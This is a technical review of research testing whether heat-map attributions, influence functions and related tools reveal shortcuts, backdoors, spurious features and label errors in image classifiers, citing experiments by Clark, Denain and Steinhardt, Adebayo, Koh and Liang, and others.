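Clark and colleagues (February 2026) question what people have inferred from the horse pictures. An LRP map marked the watermark and the model turned out to depend on it, so many concluded that LRP can reveal what a model has learned. Testing that conclusion requires other models that are given images with the same watermark but have not learned to use it as a shortcut.

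Clark's group took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the data. In the confounded version, a translucent logo appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced version it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third version had no logo. The researchers trained networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the results as AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture, which is 50% for guessing.

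| Training data | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No logo | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The first row shows that the networks trained on confounded data learned the shortcut, because their performance falls sharply when the logo stops predicting the animal. The balanced networks do about equally well on all three kinds of image.

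The researchers then computed heat maps with Integrated Gradients, two variants of LRP, a gradient-based version of SHAP and Deconvolution, a relative of Guided Backpropagation. They divided the average size of the scores in the logo's area by the average over the whole image. The ratio was around 2 when the logo was present and around 1 when it was absent, regardless of which data the network was trained on. Across all the networks, the logo's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the logo had been a shortcut or balanced noise during training explained only 2% to 3%.

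So someone who rejected every model whose heat map highlighted the logo would reject the networks without the shortcut as well as those with it. The logo always appeared in the same place, so the confounded networks could also treat an empty patch there as evidence for a cat. The maps didn't show this; the ratio for pictures without the logo stayed close to 1.

Some of these maps are defensible on the question reading. The logo received its highest scores in networks trained without it, and those networks' AUROC fell from 89.8% to 87.1% or 84.7% when it appeared. The logo evidently disturbed their outputs, and the high scores may correctly reflect that. The balanced networks may have been using the logo as a suppressor variable. But neither defence helps someone looking for shortcuts, who needs to know which networks learned to associate the logo with dogs.

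The numerical coding of brightness also mattered. With a baseline of zero, for example, the formula for Integrated Gradients gives bright pixels a large multiplier. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coding reversed, so that dark pixels had the high numbers. The pictures were the same, and the networks classified them about as well as before. With Gradient SHAP and one variant of LRP, adding the logo now lowered the scores in its area. Integrated Gradients behaved the same way for the confounded and balanced networks, while Deconvolution and the other variant of LRP still gave the logo more than its share.

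Two variants of LRP therefore gave opposite results for the same networks and pictures. Each variant's results moved in the same direction whether or not the logo had been a shortcut, so a user could not have detected the shortcut with either one. Comparing the maps without knowing the planted answer would not have revealed this.

A second experiment, on pictures of animals and vehicles, used the lightness of the whole image as the shortcut. The AUROC of networks trained with this shortcut fell from 96.8% to 64.3% when lightness no longer predicted the class. Most methods gave lightness a larger share of the importance in bright pictures and a smaller share in dark ones, whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. The exception was Deconvolution, which singled out the altered pictures only for networks that had learned the shortcut, although the effect was small.

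Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience, such as brightness and strong contrast, drives attribution far more than what the model has learned does. This is well supported for the watermark, but the experiments used one standard network design and the methods' default settings. The measure also ignored whether a score counted for or against the dog, and the researchers did not control how informative the animals themselves were.

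The horse study provides a little evidence that the maps don't depend on salience alone. Its deep network was given the same tagged pictures as the Fisher vector classifier, yet the maps for it highlighted the horse and rider rather than the tag, and removing the tag barely affected its decision. A few selected pictures and two very different classifiers can't outweigh a controlled experiment, but they suggest that the influence of salience varies. The salience problem doesn't undermine the discovery of the horse shortcut, because the evidence for it comes from the edited pictures.

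### Known answers and simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran tests without people in 2016, using reviews of books and DVDs. They trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words an explanation should list. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of these words. A simpler method removes words one at a time until the prediction changes. It performed about as well as a gradient-based method on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where removing a single word often has no effect. The score did not penalize explanations for also listing words that the model ignored.

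Their next test planted ten artificial, spurious features in the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 20% of the reviews in one class and 10% in the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. They then trained pairs of random forests, which combine many decision trees, until they had two with nearly identical validation accuracy whose test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points. A simulated user looked at explanations of a few validation reviews, marked any artificial feature that appeared in them as untrustworthy and chose the forest that depended less on the marked features. Over 800 runs, the simulated user chose the better forest more often with LIME than with the word-removal method, and did only slightly better than guessing with the gradient-based method.

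This comes closer to debugging than asking whether a map looks sensible. But the simulated user immediately recognised every artificial feature as something a model should not use, whereas a real user would have to work that out.

In such tests the planted feature can also be easier to find than the faults people worry about. Zhou and colleagues therefore varied how visible their manipulations were, for example by changing the watermark's font size, in 100 runs, 20 for each type of manipulation. They applied the manipulation only to positive images and reassigned the labels as in their other tests. This made the manipulation useful for predicting the labels however visible it was, so a good heat map should mark it in every case.

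SHAP marked large watermarks better than small ones. For the other methods, the share of the attribution that fell on the manipulation did not vary consistently with its visibility, but they did not reliably find the faint manipulations either. Zhou's group point out that people most need help with the less visible manipulations, and that no method provided that help.

Their result need not conflict with the finding that salience dominates attribution, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Zhou's group varied how visible the manipulation was in models that all had reason to use it, which measures misses. Clark's group compared models that had learned the logo as a shortcut with models that had not, which also exposes false alarms, and the same method can produce both errors.

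### Telling abnormal networks from normal ones

Zhou's group and Bastings and colleagues (2021) had studied whether attributions detect spurious features. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested a wider range of faults and required only that a faulty network's heat maps look different from those of normal networks, even if nobody could say what the difference meant.

They trained 12 normal image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, and assembled 24 abnormal ones. Ten of the abnormal classifiers were trained on noisy, stylised or adversarially altered images, which in most cases lowered their accuracy on ordinary images. The other 14 had subtler faults. Six had backdoors, and four were trained on images, some or all of which had the number of the correct class printed in a corner. Three were trained without one of the 1,000 classes, and one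 was trained on images with blurred faces.

For each picture, let $z$ be the heat map of the network under test and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ the maps of the $n$ normal networks. Denain and Steinhardt define the anomaly score as

$$A=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z,z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i,z_j)}$$

where $d$ is a measure of how different two images look to people. A score of 1.5 means that the map is, on average, half as far again from the normal maps as they are from each other. A method detects a faulty network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary test pictures is higher than that of every normal network.

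| Method | Networks trained on altered images (10) | Backdoors (6) | Spurious features (4) | Missing class or blurred faces (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. Caricatures are generated images that exaggerate what one layer of the network responds to in a picture, and they are not attributions.

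Every method detected nearly all the networks in the first column, where checking accuracy would usually have been enough. The four attribution methods each found between four and six of the 14 subtler faults. Even these counts may be slightly too high, because a 13th normal network would score above the other 12 by chance about once in 13 tries, so a useless method would detect about one of the 14 on average.

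No attribution method was best at detecting both main kinds of subtle fault. Integrated Gradients detected all four networks with spurious features but only one of the six with backdoors. Guided Backpropagation detected four of the six backdoors, although its maps had looked much the same when Adebayo's group replaced a network's weights with random numbers. A numerical comparison with 12 normal networks can evidently reveal traces of a fault even when the method did poorly in an earlier test.

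The backdoor results changed completely when Denain and Steinhardt tested whether pictures that bring out the fault have higher anomaly scores than others. All four attribution methods reached an AUROC of at least 94%, including Integrated Gradients, which had missed five of the six networks. The likely reason is that ordinary pictures do not contain the trigger, so the backdoor is inactive on them and a normal-looking map may be accurate. Heat maps were therefore very informative once someone had a picture with the trigger, but a person searching for a backdoor does not have one.

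This success did not extend to all faults or all backdoors. For the spurious class numbers, Integrated Gradients scored 77% to 85% on three of the networks and 42% on the fourth, while Grad-CAM stayed close to chance on all four. Denain and Steinhardt note that Lin and colleagues (2020), who used more sophisticated backdoors, found that most of the seven attribution methods they tested could not locate the triggers. A good result with a simple trigger may not carry over to one that an attacker has designed to be inconspicuous.

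### Finding and repairing shortcuts in 2026

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026), Delzer and Bender tested methods for finding and repairing shortcuts. Their data included coloured squares, celebrity portraits, tissue samples from two hospitals and microscope pictures of ovarian follicles. To make the search difficult, they limited most versions of the data to 1,000 images for training and validation, with only ten in each group that broke the link between the shortcut and the label.

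In one version, the task was to recognise smiles, and a watermark was bold in 98% of the smiling portraits and faint in 98% of the others. The network was right on 94% of the validation images, which had the same bias, but on only 51% of balanced test images, which is close to guessing. Validation accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers then used SpRAy to sort the images by shortcut, for example into bold and faint watermarks. They obtained usable labels for all the images in five of nine versions of the data. The labels were nearly perfect for the squares, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was the person's gender, SpRAy gave no usable labels.

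The watermark results give the counts that case reports lack. Twenty portraits broke the pattern: ten unsmiling people had a bold watermark, and ten smiling people had a faint one. SpRAy put 42 portraits into these two groups and was right about 13, so it missed seven of the 20 and wrongly added 29. This task was harder than the horse pictures because every portrait had a watermark and only its strength varied. The poor labels still surprised Delzer and Bender, since a watermark had been the showcase for SpRAy.

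Some failures occurred because SpRAy grouped images by patterns other than the planted shortcut. In one set of tissue samples, it grouped them by a black bar that covered part of a few images instead of by the planted colour difference between hospitals. Among the blond and non-blond portraits, it often grouped images by background colour. Delzer and Bender suspect that both features had become linked to the labels by chance. If so, these groups may reflect real shortcuts that counted as failures because only the planted shortcut was scored as correct.

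The search also needed a lot of human help, because fully automatic grouping almost never gave usable labels. The researchers plotted the maps as points and drew the boundaries by hand, after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have reproduced their results. They also couldn't choose settings by how clear the heat maps looked, because readable maps of the portraits did not always produce good groups, while less attractive maps of the squares often did.

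Repairing the network worked better than discovering the shortcut, at least when the researchers supplied the correct groups. On the smile data, a method that penalises sensitivity to the shortcut raised the average accuracy across groups from 51.3% to 68.7%. The same method reached only 57.0% with SpRAy's labels. The most consistent method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, does not need group labels and reached 79.6%. It alters each image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If only the watermark has changed, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. The teacher here was another network, trained on balanced data, so the results show how the method performs with a reliable teacher.

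In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use attributions to decide which layer of a network to edit. Their method can repair a backdoor or spurious correlation with as few as one cleaned image, but it starts from matching images with and without the offending feature, so someone must already have found the fault.

These planted-answer tests do not show what a person would conclude from a map. Clark and colleagues expect practitioners to treat a watermark with two or three times the average importance as relevant, but they did not ask any practitioners. Denain and Steinhardt's detector compares each map with those of 12 normal networks, which a hospital with one model does not have. A reader might overlook a correctly marked shortcut, as Lapuschkin's group overlooked the padding around the aeroplanes, or notice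 it and think it harmless. A map that matches the planted answer poorly might still make someone curious enough to edit the right part of the image.

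## Heat maps as a test for four kinds of bug, including label errors

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of bug in image classifiers and checked whether heat maps revealed them. They then showed people the maps and asked them to judge faulty models. Two of the bugs, a spurious background and flipped labels, were in the training data. The others were weights reset to random values after training and inputs unlike the training data.

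### What the maps showed

For the bugs in the training data, the researchers trained a small network on 8,600 photographs to tell birds from dogs. Without bugs in the data, it classified 94% of test images correctly. To plant a spurious background, they placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of pictures showing only sky or bamboo as the matching animal, so it had learned the backgrounds. Zhou's group later found that a model trained on these images can also recognise the animals.

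The researchers compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with two reference maps of where the importance should fall. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. The strict reference map puts all the importance on the background and none on the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, while a squared version of SmoothGrad and a related method, VarGrad, scored below 0.08. The relaxed reference map weights the strict one by the method's own map of the background without an animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this map, and Adebayo's group concluded that the methods' maps do identify the spurious background.

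The relaxed key is too lenient to support that conclusion. A method scores well on it if its map of the background barely changes when an animal is added, even if the map is nearly blank there. VarGrad scored highest on the relaxed key, at 0.98, but 0.075 on the strict one. The published scores also come only from the network that had learned the backgrounds. Clark's group later found that maps highlight a watermark whether or not it was a shortcut in training, so a sound network's maps might have highlighted the sky and bamboo too.

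To test reset weights, the researchers took VGG-16, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random values one layer after another, starting at the output. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution, DeepTaylor, PatternNet, Pattern Attribution and one variant of LRP hardly changed as the upper layers were reset. These methods keep mostly positive quantities as they work back towards the pixels. Multiplying many matrices of positive numbers pushes the result towards a single pattern whatever the starting signal, so the map contains very little information about the upper layers.

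A network with random upper layers is easy to spot without a heat map because its predictions collapse, so the test is more useful for judging the methods. Five of the methods that ignored the upper layers were also in the background test, on the smaller network, and scored between 0.80 and 0.85 against the relaxed key. A method can therefore pass the background test while barely reflecting the layers that turn visual patterns into a decision. For these methods, the error reading seems right.

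To test unfamiliar inputs, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on ImageNet. They compared the resulting maps with those of a network trained on clothing. The gradient maps from the clothing and digit networks looked alike, with an SSIM of 0.70, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was only 0.001. Most of the other methods also had rank correlations near zero. Someone comparing such maps by eye could easily miss a problem that a program comparing the rankings would catch.

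Adebayo's group planted label errors by flipping the labels of 10% of the bird and dog photographs, which lowered test accuracy to 88%. They compared two heat maps of the same training photograph, one from a network trained with the correct label and one from a network trained with the wrong label. For every method, the structural similarity (SSIM) of the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. They concluded that heat maps might be ineffective for finding label errors.

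### What 54 testers decided

The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Each question showed photographs of four dog breeds, each with the model's predicted breed and a heat map. Participants said whether the model was ready for sale, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason by picking one of four prepared answers or writing their own.

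The researchers trained a larger network to recognise ten dog breeds, with a normal version and one for each kind of bug. In the version with spurious backgrounds, each breed had its own scene, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. They made the heat maps with the gradient method, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. The table gives the median ratings for three of the models, with the mean in brackets where the paper reports it.

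| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Spurious backgrounds | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

One of these figures must be wrong. A median of 2 means that at least half the ratings were 2 or higher, so the mean must be at least 1.5, not 1.31. The paper may have swapped the medians for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. Either way, participants clearly rejected the model with wrong labels.

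Participants were much less sure about the spurious backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, they rated that model slightly higher on average than the normal one. With the other two methods, they rated it at least about a point and a half lower, though some would still have sold it. This drop isn't clearly due to the maps, because the study had no control condition. Participants also saw the dogs against the planted scenes, and the photographs alone might have made some of them suspicious.

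When participants explained their decisions about the background model, most said that the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, whichever method they saw. Many still did not think this serious enough to reject the model. When the model had been trained on wrong labels or had its top layer reset, or when the dogs belonged to unfamiliar breeds, participants mostly based their decisions on the model's wrong predictions.

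A NeurIPS reviewer of *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) objected that participants could pick only one reason, and that a wrong breed name is more obvious than an odd heat map. Participants could write that they had used both, and did so in six of the 1,130 answers, but picking a prepared answer takes less effort. The reviewer suggested asking only about correct predictions. The test of the background model came close to this, because participants saw it on images with the scenes it had learned, where its predictions were presumably mostly right. Participants had little to judge by except the pictures and the maps, and they were less sure about this fault than about any other.

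Adebayo's group caution that people may have relied on the predictions because they could check a dog's breed themselves, and might not rely on them in a field they know nothing about. That is a fair limit on the finding, but it would be an odd argument for heat maps. A lay person who can't tell whether a scan shows a tumour probably doesn't know where the map should point either. A radiologist can judge both, much as the participants could with dogs.

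The low rating for wrong labels also doesn't show that people can find label errors. In this part of the study the researchers randomised every training label, so the model could do little better than guess among ten breeds. But the bird and dog network, with 10% of its labels flipped, was still right on 88% of test images. If a tester judged that network by four of its predictions, all four would be right about 60% of the time, and the tester would then see nothing wrong.

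### Why heat maps miss label errors

The calculation of a picture's heat map does not use the picture's training label, so the label can affect the map only through the network's weights, which thousands of other examples also shaped.

Suppose a photograph of a cat has the label "dog". If the network has learned enough from other photographs to call it a cat anyway, a map that marks the ears and whiskers is correct and looks the same as it would with the right label. If the network has memorised the wrong label, the map may still mark the ears and whiskers, because the network recognises this photograph by those features. And if the wrong label makes the network misclassify a different cat, the user isn't looking at the mislabelled photograph that caused the error.

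With two classes, the prediction can reverse without changing the map. If the network gives "bird" a probability of $p$, it gives "dog" $1-p$. The gradients of these two outputs differ only in sign, and the version of the gradient method that Adebayo's group used discards the sign.

Another of the NeurIPS reviewers proposed explaining the network's loss instead of its output. The loss $L$ measures how far the output is from the recorded label $y$, so it does depend on the label. But for a network with a single output $f$, the gradient of the loss is

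$$\frac{\partial L(f(x),y)}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial f$ is the same for every pixel, so it strengthens or weakens the whole map, and rescaling the map for display removes this effect. When the researchers repeated the label test with maps of the loss, the SSIM for most methods was still between 0.72 and 0.81. The rank correlations were between 0.69 and 0.83, so the loss maps, unlike the clothing maps, did order the pixels in similar ways. The size of the loss is the useful clue to a wrong label, and it is one number per training example that can be computed without a map.

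### Ranking the training examples

A more direct way to look for label errors is to estimate how much each training example affected the model. One could remove an example, retrain the model and see what changed, but doing this for every example would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. When example $z$ is removed from a training set of $n$ examples, the loss on an example $z'$ changes by approximately

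$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

Each gradient is taken with respect to the model's weights and gives the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how sharply that loss curves as the weights move in each direction.

To look for label errors, Koh and Liang set $z'=z$. The result, now usually called self-influence, estimates how much worse the model would do on an example if it had not been trained on it. A wrong label tends to have high self-influence because the other examples contradict it. For logistic regression with two classes, their formula reduces to

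$$\frac{1}{n}\,p^2\,x^\top H^{-1}x,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the label other than the recorded one. An example therefore ranks high if the model disagrees with its label and few similar examples constrain the model. Ranking by loss takes only the disagreement into account.

Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam. They then simulated someone who checks the emails in ranked order and corrects every flipped label they find. Over 40 repetitions, ranking by self-influence took fewer checks to repair the data than ranking by loss or checking at random.

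They also planted a fault in hospital records of 20,000 diabetic patients. Three of the 24 young children in the data had been readmitted to hospital. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four were readmissions, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. Inspecting the model's coefficients did not expose the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one that marked a patient as a child. But for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. These four were correctly labelled, so influence can also expose a fault in how the data were selected.

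Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of deep networks. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid the assumption with a method called TracIn, which uses copies of the weights saved during training. A training step on example $z$ moves the weights against the gradient of its loss, and this lowers the loss on $z'$ to the extent that the two gradients point the same way. TracIn adds up these effects:

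$$\text{TracIn}(z,z')=\sum_i \eta_i\,\nabla L(w_i,z)\cdot\nabla L(w_i,z')$$

Here $w_i$ are the weights at the $i$-th saved point and $\eta_i$ is the size of the training steps around it. For self-influence, each term is $\eta_i$ times the squared length of the example's gradient.

Pruthi's group tested TracIn on CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They mislabelled 10% of the photographs, giving each the wrong label that a network trained on correct data had rated most likely, so that the errors were plausible. The network they then trained ended up reproducing 99.6% of all the labels, including at least 96% of the wrong ones, but the earlier copies of its weights date from before it had memorised so many of the errors.

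The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with fewer than 50% for influence functions and a third method, representer points. Someone who checked the first 10,000 photographs in TracIn's order would come across more than 4,000 of the 5,000 errors, compared with about 1,000 in random order. They would also check nearly 6,000 correct labels and could still miss almost 1,000 wrong ones.

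In an appendix, Adebayo and colleagues tested self-influence on the labels they had flipped. For 50 examples, a checker would have had to go through 11% of the training set on average. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports a result close to TracIn's for handwritten digits. Over 80% of the errors were in the first 20% of a ranking by a score closely related to influence functions. The test has since become a routine benchmark. *Integrated Influence* (2025) and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) plant errors in 10% of the labels and measure how well self-influence separates the mislabeled examples from the rest.

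Methods that find label errors in small, clear images may work less well on medical ones. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) looked for the training examples that contributed most to a particular misclassification. For a misclassified handwritten digit, all ten of the most harmful examples had flipped labels. For a scan from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, only three of the ten did. Some of the harmful scans had odd patterns or artefacts, which may be useful to know. Each result comes from a single misclassified image, so the comparison doesn't show how large the difference usually is.

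### From a ranking to corrected labels

Koh and Liang simulated their checker, and Pruthi and colleagues assume that a person inspecting the list would recognise the errors. A simulated checker corrects every wrong label and never changes a right one. This is a reasonable assumption for a clear photograph of a frog, but much less so for an X-ray on which specialists disagree, where seeing the example on the list might be enough to persuade someone to change a correct label.

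*Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) describes CINCER, a system that gives annotators evidence for checking suspicious labels. CINCER flags a label when the model assigns a much higher probability to another one. It then shows the annotator the flagged example beside a training example that strongly supports the model's prediction. For instance, if an annotator has labelled a digit 1 and the model predicts 7, the second picture is an influential training example labelled 7. The annotator can correct either label, so if the flag is a false alarm, they may find and fix an older labelling mistake that caused it.

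Teso's group found ordinary influence functions too unstable for choosing the second picture, partly because wrong labels distort the matrix $H$. They replaced $H$ with the Fisher information matrix, a related measure of curvature that works better when training stops short of a minimum. They report that cleaning both examples produces substantially better data and models.

Real annotators have worked with other flagging tools. *CLEANANERCorp* (2024) is a corrected version of a collection of Arabic text with names marked in it. The researchers first ran Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels at odds with a model's predictions, and checked by hand the 1,945 problems it flagged. An annotator then went through the whole collection again, which brought the total of corrected or added labels to 9,605, about 6.4% of the data. Even if every flag was right, Cleanlab had found only about a fifth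 of the errors. It flagged little more than 1% of the data, so this result is not directly comparable with searching the first 20% of a ranking, but it is a reason not to assume that natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

*Help the machine to help you* (2025) studied label cleaning outside the laboratory. Users reported their locations, and a model that used sensor readings could prompt them to reconsider their answers. Its approach, skeptical learning, compares the model's confidence with the user's label and does not rank training examples by influence, so neither of these projects tests whether influence scores help people correct labels.

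### Highlighting parts of the training examples

A ranking of training examples doesn't show what made each one influential. Koh and Liang had already derived a formula for the influence of single features within a training example. By this formula, much of the four children's influence in the hospital data came from the feature that marked them as children. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) developed the idea for text in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* and called it training-feature attribution.

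One of their tests used film reviews that contain a numerical rating, such as 8/10, which a classifier can use instead of the reviewer's opinion. Changing the rating to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones flipped 38% of the predictions, so the classifier did rely on it. Integrated Gradients placed a number from 1 to 10 among its top five words for 78% of the reviews. The benefit of combining methods evidently depends on which ones are combined, since the figure was 99% for the best combination but only 53% and 48% for two others.

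Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, extended the approach to images. Their influence score is the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of a training image and a test image. They take the gradient of this score with respect to the training image's pixels to produce a heat map of that image, which changes with the prediction being explained. For example, in a training photograph of a person with a dog, the heat map highlights whichever of the two the test image shows.

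They also tried influence functions but found the results less satisfactory. Earlier work had reported that these tend to pick out mislabelled or unusual examples, and the same ones for many different test images. That makes them less useful for explaining one prediction but helps with finding label errors. Two rankings of the same training data can therefore differ without either being wrong, as two heat maps can under the question reading.

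To check the maps, Bacha and George kept only the highest-scoring pixels of a training image, replaced the rest with an average value and trained the network on the altered image for one more step. Across 1,000 pairs of images, keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083, so the maps mark pixels that matter for learning. The advantage shrank as they kept more pixels, and at 70% it was no longer statistically clear.

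For their main demonstration, they planted a shortcut by adding a red square to the corner of the training images that showed sheep, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. On test images without the square, the network often called sheep cows. In one such misclassified image, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the sheep, which gave no hint of the cause. The most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the new maps highlighted the square.

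Bacha and George argue that methods confined to the test image cannot reveal a feature missing from it. This is slightly overstated, since a map could correctly mark the empty corner as evidence for a cow. But a blank corner would puzzle most people, while a red square on one sheep after another is easy to recognise as a fault.

Their evidence comes from examples and measurements, without participants. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did run a small study with language researchers, who found artefacts more effectively with the combined method than with feature attribution or influential examples alone. However, the procedure needs test cases that expose the fault, and they consider assembling them the hardest part. Someone who doesn't yet suspect a shortcut may have no such cases. Adebayo examined this situation for heat maps in a 2022 follow-up.

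## Whether people notice a spurious feature they were not told about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) begin *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* with the example of an engineer who must decide whether a hospital can use a trained network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. Nobody has told her that the network relies on a hospital tag in the images. The researchers ask whether explanations would alert her. They call a spurious feature a signal, which is known if the person checking the model already has it in mind and unknown otherwise.

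Adebayo's doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (2022), describes two ways to look for an unknown signal. The engineer can list signals that the model might be using and test for each one. This works only if the real signal is on her list and the method does not also flag models that ignore it. Or she can look at explanations of ordinary inputs, hoping that a faulty model's explanations will look odd. Adebayo thought it fairly obvious in advance that neither approach was likely to work well.

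### Planting a signal and checking that the model uses it

The researchers trained networks on three tasks: sorting X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development (the bone-age task), grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted one of three signals in the training images: a small tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a background blur. They class the tag and the stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible, though a careful viewer might notice it. They paired each signal with a single class. In the bone-age task, for example, every pre-puberty X-ray carried the tag.

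To confirm that a network had learned the signal, they calculated a spurious score. Let $f(x)$ be the class that the network predicts for image $x$, let $x^{+}$ be the same image with the signal added, and let $j$ be the class that goes with the signal. The score is

$$\Pr\bigl[f(x^{+})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\bigr].$$

If the network assigns 100 untagged X-rays to other stages, and pasting the tag onto them changes 90 of the predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. They trained five networks of each kind and averaged the results.

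This check deals with Zhou's objection to the group's 2020 data, where the network could have used the animal instead of the background. It shows that the tag is usually enough to change the prediction, but the network may still use the bones, whether or not there is a tag.

### Three measures for heat maps

The researchers tested the gradient method, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The heat map $E_s$ comes from a spurious network and $E_n$ from a normal one. As before, $x$ is an image without the signal and $x^{+}$ is the same image with it. The answer key $G$ is a map that puts all the importance on the signal, and $S$ is the structural similarity (SSIM) of two maps.

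- The known-signal measure is $S(E_s(x^{+}),\,G)$. A high value means that the spurious network's map marks the signal when the signal is in the image.
- The cause-for-concern measure is $S(E_s(x),\,E_n(x))$. Despite its name, a high value is bad: the two networks' maps of an ordinary image look alike, so nothing would make the engineer suspicious.
- The false-alarm measure is $S(E_n(x^{+}),\,E_s(x^{+}))$. A high value means that on images with the signal, the normal network's maps look like those of the spurious one, so she might reject a sound network.

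A variant of the false-alarm measure, $S(E_n(x^{+}),\,G)$, compares the normal network's map with the answer key. These are the results for the tag in the bone-age task.

| Measure | Desirable value | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | high | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | low | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
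| False alarm | low | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against answer key | low | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Guided Backpropagation is the best method in the first row and the worst in the other three. Someone who tested only spurious networks on tagged X-rays would recommend it, but would hesitate after also testing normal networks. Both results may occur because the method's maps barely depend on a network's upper layers. If the maps tend to mark a bright tag regardless of what the network has learned, they will match the answer key whether the network is spurious or normal.

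To tell whether a network uses the tag, an engineer needs maps that match the answer key better when the network uses the tag than when it doesn't. The difference between the first row and the last is 0.09 for the gradient, 0.13 for SmoothGrad, 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and 0.20 for Guided Backpropagation. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation does about as well as the best of the others, despite its false alarms. On the dog photographs, the differences nearly disappear, at −0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.07 respectively. A normal network's maps of tagged dogs matched the answer key about as well as a spurious network's did. Clark's group found much the same with watermarks in 2026.

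### Is a similarity of 0.37 high?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that the methods do not reveal the tag or the stripes when the signal is unknown. Their own guide to SSIM makes this hard to accept for three of the four methods. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.75, fits their conclusion. The values for the gradient (0.37), SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are all weak. If a spurious network's maps look only weakly like a normal network's, they might well strike someone as odd.

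A low value does not prove detection either. Two normal networks that start training from different random weights also produce different maps, and the published tables do not give the similarity between them. If that similarity were also 0.37, the value would not help the engineer tell an abnormal network from a normal one. Denain and Steinhardt's anomaly score accounts for this by dividing by the differences among normal networks.

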